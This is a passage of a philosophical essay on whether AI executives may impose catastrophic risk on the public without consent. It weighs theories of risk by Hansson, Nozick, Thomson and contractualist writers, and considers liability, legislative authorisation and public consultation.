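If all three are true, those executives cannot accept the risk, however well they weigh it.

The second premise is the hardest to deny. Executives and their families would also suffer in a catastrophe, but they are a tiny fraction of the people at risk. A critic could reply that the risk is too small to matter. Häggström agrees that some risks are, and would not object to a release with a one in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, far lower than his chance of dying when he crosses a street. But no developer has shown that its risk is anywhere near that low.

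### Risks that nobody agreed to

The first premise is too strong, because ordinary life is full of risks nobody agreed to. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that if everyone had to consent, any resident could veto all driving in a town, and any neighbour could veto a coal fire. People would keep blocking each other, creating "a society of stalemates". Philosophers have therefore tried to work out when someone may put others at risk without asking them.

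Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) starts from strong individual rights. In that tradition, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, so it is not obvious when a chance of serious harm becomes too small to count. Nozick considers whether society should forbid a risky act, allow it if the person pays anyone who gets hurt, or allow it if the person pays everyone exposed to the risk. He lets payment replace consent only where getting consent in advance would be impossible or very expensive, and where the act would not frighten people who expect to be compensated.

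The act must also be valuable enough. A train may endanger a passer-by as much as being forced to play Russian roulette with enough empty chambers, but society allows trains because they are useful. Nozick admits that this requires some social mechanism for deciding which acts are useful enough, and that without a government nobody is entitled to make that decision. So even his theory, which strongly protects individual freedom, does not let the railway owner judge whether the railway is worth the danger. He also notes that many acts may each pose too little risk to worry anyone but be dangerous in total.

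In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) doubts that people have a right against risk as such. In her example, a man clearing his land throws a log onto a road, and another man who walks to work that way sees it in time to avoid tripping. If creating the risk violated the walker's rights, it would also seem to violate the rights of everyone who might conceivably have tripped, including someone in Hong Kong that day. Limiting the right to high risks does not solve this, because the log might cause a bruise or a broken neck, so there is no single risk to measure. Thomson still thinks it is wrong to play Russian roulette on someone, even if the gun doesn't fire and the victim never finds out, because the player has imposed a high risk of death without a good reason.

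On her account, an executive could act wrongly by releasing a dangerous model even if it never hurt anyone, but a good enough reason could justify the release without anyone's consent. She does not settle who should judge whether the reason is good enough, which is the main question when a company's income depends on the answer.

Hansson gives the most useful replacement for the first premise. He begins with a right not to be put at risk by others and asks what could override it. A greater total benefit is not enough, because a factory's neighbours could then bear all its health risks while other people took the profits. Requiring each risky act to benefit everyone it endangers would be too strict, because a stranger's car journey does not benefit the pedestrians it passes. But pedestrians may benefit from a system in which everyone is allowed to drive. People can also exchange different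 risks, as when two people each live near a factory that makes goods for the other.

Such a system could still be unfair if one class did all the dangerous work and ended up only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore concludes that a person may be put at risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. He calls this a preliminary proposal, and it would need much more detail before a regulator could apply it.

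Driving passes this test fairly easily, but frontier AI may not, because most people cannot impose a comparable risk on an AI company in return. A farmer who never uses a model could die in an AI-assisted pandemic just as a shareholder could, but would receive far less of the benefit. Cheaper medicine or better crops might eventually make the exchange fair, though somebody would have to make sure that the farmer got them. A developer can therefore go ahead without asking everyone, but it needs to be able to justify the risk to the farmer, not only show that the total benefits exceed the total harms.

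### Before or after the harm

Contractualists hold that an act is right if the person doing it can justify it to each person it affects. Most of them deny that small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a grave loss to one. They disagree about whether the justification should depend on each person's chances before the act or on what eventually happens to that person.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains the dispute with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of a full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick chooses the second because it is the better bet for every child, and a doctor with only one patient would choose it too. T. M. Scanlon, who developed this form of contractualism, originally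 judged by the outcome, which favours the first vaccine because the second would kill about 1,000 children and death is much worse than a paralysed leg.

Frick's approach offers developers a good defence. If a model would speed up medical research enough to improve everyone's prospects, the company could tell each person that releasing it was the best bet for them at the time. But the company would need to know the probabilities, and the claim would have to be true of each person, not just on average. An 80-year-old with cancer might gain a lot from faster research and lose only a few years in a catastrophe, while a healthy child could lose a whole life.

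Rüger rejects Frick's approach even where the probabilities are known. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of them made of weaker glass. You must let him either kill the hostage in that box or fire at the other 25, who will survive behind thicker glass but be disfigured. If you can see who is in the weaker box, contractualists agree that you should save that person. If the boxes are opaque, Frick's reasoning favours letting the villain kill whoever is in it, because each hostage has only a one in 26 chance of being that person. Rüger thinks that not knowing who the victim is should make no difference.

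A developer releasing a model almost never knows who the victims will be. If a model with many millions of users makes fraud or cyberattacks easier, the developer can be nearly certain that the release will seriously harm someone. Frick would discount each person's complaint because that person is unlikely to be the victim. If Rüger is right, the developer also has to justify the release to the eventual victim, which will be difficult if everyone else gains only a little convenience.

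With the vaccine, the children's outcomes are independent, so some deaths are almost certain. In a global catastrophe, people's fates are linked, so probably nobody will die, but everybody might. Counting only near-certain victims would miss this danger, and discounting each person's complaint could make it look minor. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) argues against the most popular versions of both approaches and holds that we should sometimes prevent a small risk that a large number of people will suffer serious harm.

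### Paying instead of asking

Since a developer cannot ask everyone for consent, it might promise to pay for any damage. Liability works fairly well for limited harms. If a faulty model lets criminals lock a small firm's files, a court can order the developer to cover the loss, and the prospect of paying gives the developer a reason to be careful. But Nozick argues that some injuries cannot be compensated, and that the person who takes the risk may be unable to pay.

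A large AI accident could involve both. At the earlier value of £2 million per life, an accident that killed a million people would cost £2 trillion, which hardly any company could pay. This limit on what a company can pay also weakens its incentive to prevent such accidents. Suppose a developer has assets of £100 billion and its model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing £10 trillion of damage. Removing that risk would save society £10 billion on average, but would save the developer only £100 million, because it can't lose more than its assets.

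Insurance can compensate outsiders up to the limit of the policy. An insurer can also refuse cover or charge a careless developer more, which gives someone outside the company some influence before the release. Losses above the limit fall on the victims, or on taxpayers, who did not accept the risk either, if the government steps in as it might after a rocket accident.

Nozick's third rule would require the developer to pay everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not anything goes wrong. The payment would be £2 each for a one in a million chance of killing everyone, and £200 for a one in 10,000 chance. Nozick expected such payments to be enormously expensive to administer, and in this case nobody can work out the right amount. Someone who receives £2 also hasn't agreed to the risk, and might have refused the deal.

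He suggests a partial remedy for people who die, which is that they could sell the right to their compensation while they are alive and spend the money themselves. But nobody would buy the right to compensation for a catastrophe that left no court to award it and no one to collect it. Liability and insurance can therefore replace consent for many ordinary harms, but not for extinction.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises a further difficulty for Frick's approach, arguing that it cannot support the conclusion that victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. A developer that defended its release as a good bet for everyone would need some other reason to compensate the people it harmed. Thomson can supply one, because she thinks people have a claim against others not to cause them harm, even by accident, although whether the person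 who caused the harm was at fault affects what that person owes afterwards.

### Whether the public has authorised anyone

Customers of AI companies can accept risks only for themselves, as passengers on a private rocket do. A student who uses a model to revise for an exam cannot accept a risk of cyberattacks on behalf of a hospital patient. Executives therefore cannot show that the public has given them authority by pointing to the millions of people who choose to use AI models and often pay for them. Many customers also know little about the risk, so their use is weak evidence that they have accepted it even for themselves.

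The law also lets people form companies and gives directors authority to run them. That authority comes from the shareholders and covers the company's own affairs. Limited liability makes matters worse for outsiders, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested and victims bear any losses the company cannot compensate.

Developers have a better argument where a legislature has decided not to intervene. California's legislators considered the dangers of frontier AI and deliberately left developers to choose their own precautions. New York's governor insisted on dropping a ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk. These were democratic choices, so a developer that complies with the resulting laws can claim some public permission to operate. It can claim much less where legislators have not yet considered the subject.

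Even clear permission to operate does not give someone authority to accept a risk for others. People allowed to drive cannot consent to injury on a pedestrian's behalf, and they remain liable if they drive carelessly. A legislature could go further and limit the risk itself, or appoint an official to consent for the public, as NASA's Administrator does. The British business committee wants a government that answers to Parliament to make this kind of decision.

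A government cannot authorise a risk for people abroad. A voter in California has some influence over OpenAI, while a voter in Kenya has none, although a pandemic or a runaway model could kill both. Aviation handles a smaller version of this problem by requiring scheduled airlines to get permission from the countries they fly over, although the people under the flight path do not consent individually. A developer that releases a model in one country needs no equivalent permission from the other countries it could harm. Governments could agree on common limits by treaty, but a dictatorship's signature would be weak evidence of what its people wanted.

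Governments have accepted risks on behalf of outsiders before. In 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström recounts that three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The project tested the bomb anyway, and the atmosphere did not ignite. But a wartime government had secretly accepted a possible risk to everyone alive, nearly all of whom lived in other countries.

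Future people cannot authorise anyone to accept a risk for them. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ more people might live on Earth, over a million times its present population. Future people cannot consent to a delay either, so requiring their consent would rule out every option. The best anyone can do is act as their trustee and consider their interests. Executives who own shares in the company would be poor trustees, because a trustee should not profit from gambling with someone else's property. Elected politicians have a weaker conflict of interest, but they tend to favour people who can vote now.

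### Who speaks for the people who would benefit

Outsiders can also lose from a delay they never agreed to. Suppose a model would help researchers find a treatment that saved 100,000 lives a year. If delaying the model by six months delayed the treatment by as long, 50,000 people would die who might have lived. Most of them would have no more say in the decision than the possible victims of a release.

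According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development if it had less than a 2% chance of causing human extinction, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström thinks the present risk is well above 10%, and adds that such a limit is dangerous if developers apply it to each new model. If each release had a 2% chance of causing extinction, 35 releases would be more likely than not to cause it.

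Thomson would distinguish between people harmed by a model's release and patients who die because it was withheld. She holds that people have a claim not to be harmed by others but no claim to be saved, so only the victims of the release could complain that the company violated their rights. Someone who judges acts purely by their results would reply that a death from delay is as bad as a death from an attack. That is reasonable when the numbers of deaths are similar and fairly well known. But extinction would permanently remove all the model's benefits, whereas a delay leaves most of them available later, though not to the patients who die in the meantime.

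The developer often speaks for these patients, and it may know better than anyone what its model can do. But it earns money from the release, so someone independent should challenge its estimate of the benefits as well as its estimate of the risk. Patients' groups and hospitals could describe their own needs directly, but they would not speak for everyone either. Someone with a terminal illness may accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for a possible cure, while a healthy neighbour would refuse. Since a release exposes them both, neither can choose for the other. A government has to answer to both, so it has a better claim to decide than the developer or the patients.

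### Asking the public

The public can approve of a risk that is still unjustified. A majority vote, for example, would not make it fair to go ahead with a release whose dangers fell mostly on a minority. Van Lier and colleagues, writing about autonomous robots, distinguish what people accept from what is ethically acceptable. They call a remaining risk acceptable only if there are credible limits to the harm, someone can justify the risk publicly, and the judgement can change when new facts appear. The justification also depends on who could get protection or compensation. They add that a low probability does not by itself make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable.

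Developers have made little use of public opinion so far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer zero on whether it consults the public or regulators about how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic has consulted the public on a different question, which principles an AI model should follow. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose such principles. Their list overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half and put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on it showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

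The experiment suggests that ordinary people can contribute usefully to technical decisions and that their priorities differ from a company's. Its organisers did not ask them whether to release a model, how much risk to run or who should decide, and 1,000 Americans could not have authorised a risk for the rest of the world. Abiri criticises the long "constitution" Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 for neither mentioning the experiment nor using its lessons. He praises the document's openness, but argues that publishing a company's intentions does not give the company democratic authority. Publishing a safety framework or a system card does not give it that authority either.

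Consultation can also be a formality. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) warns that some approaches may be democratic in name only, depending on how they turn people's views into rules. It cites Schuster and Kilov, who argue that all the current proposals fail in this way. A company that runs a citizens' panel, chooses the questions and remains free to ignore the answers learns what people think but gives them no power over the decision.

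Häggström wants AI risk to be a central issue in elections and voters to understand it well, which is a much more demanding standard. Voters cannot study every new model, but they could choose representatives who set the limit on risk and decide who may apply it, much as representatives do for rocket launches. An election in one country would still leave out people in other countries, so a risk that could reach the whole world would also need agreement between governments.
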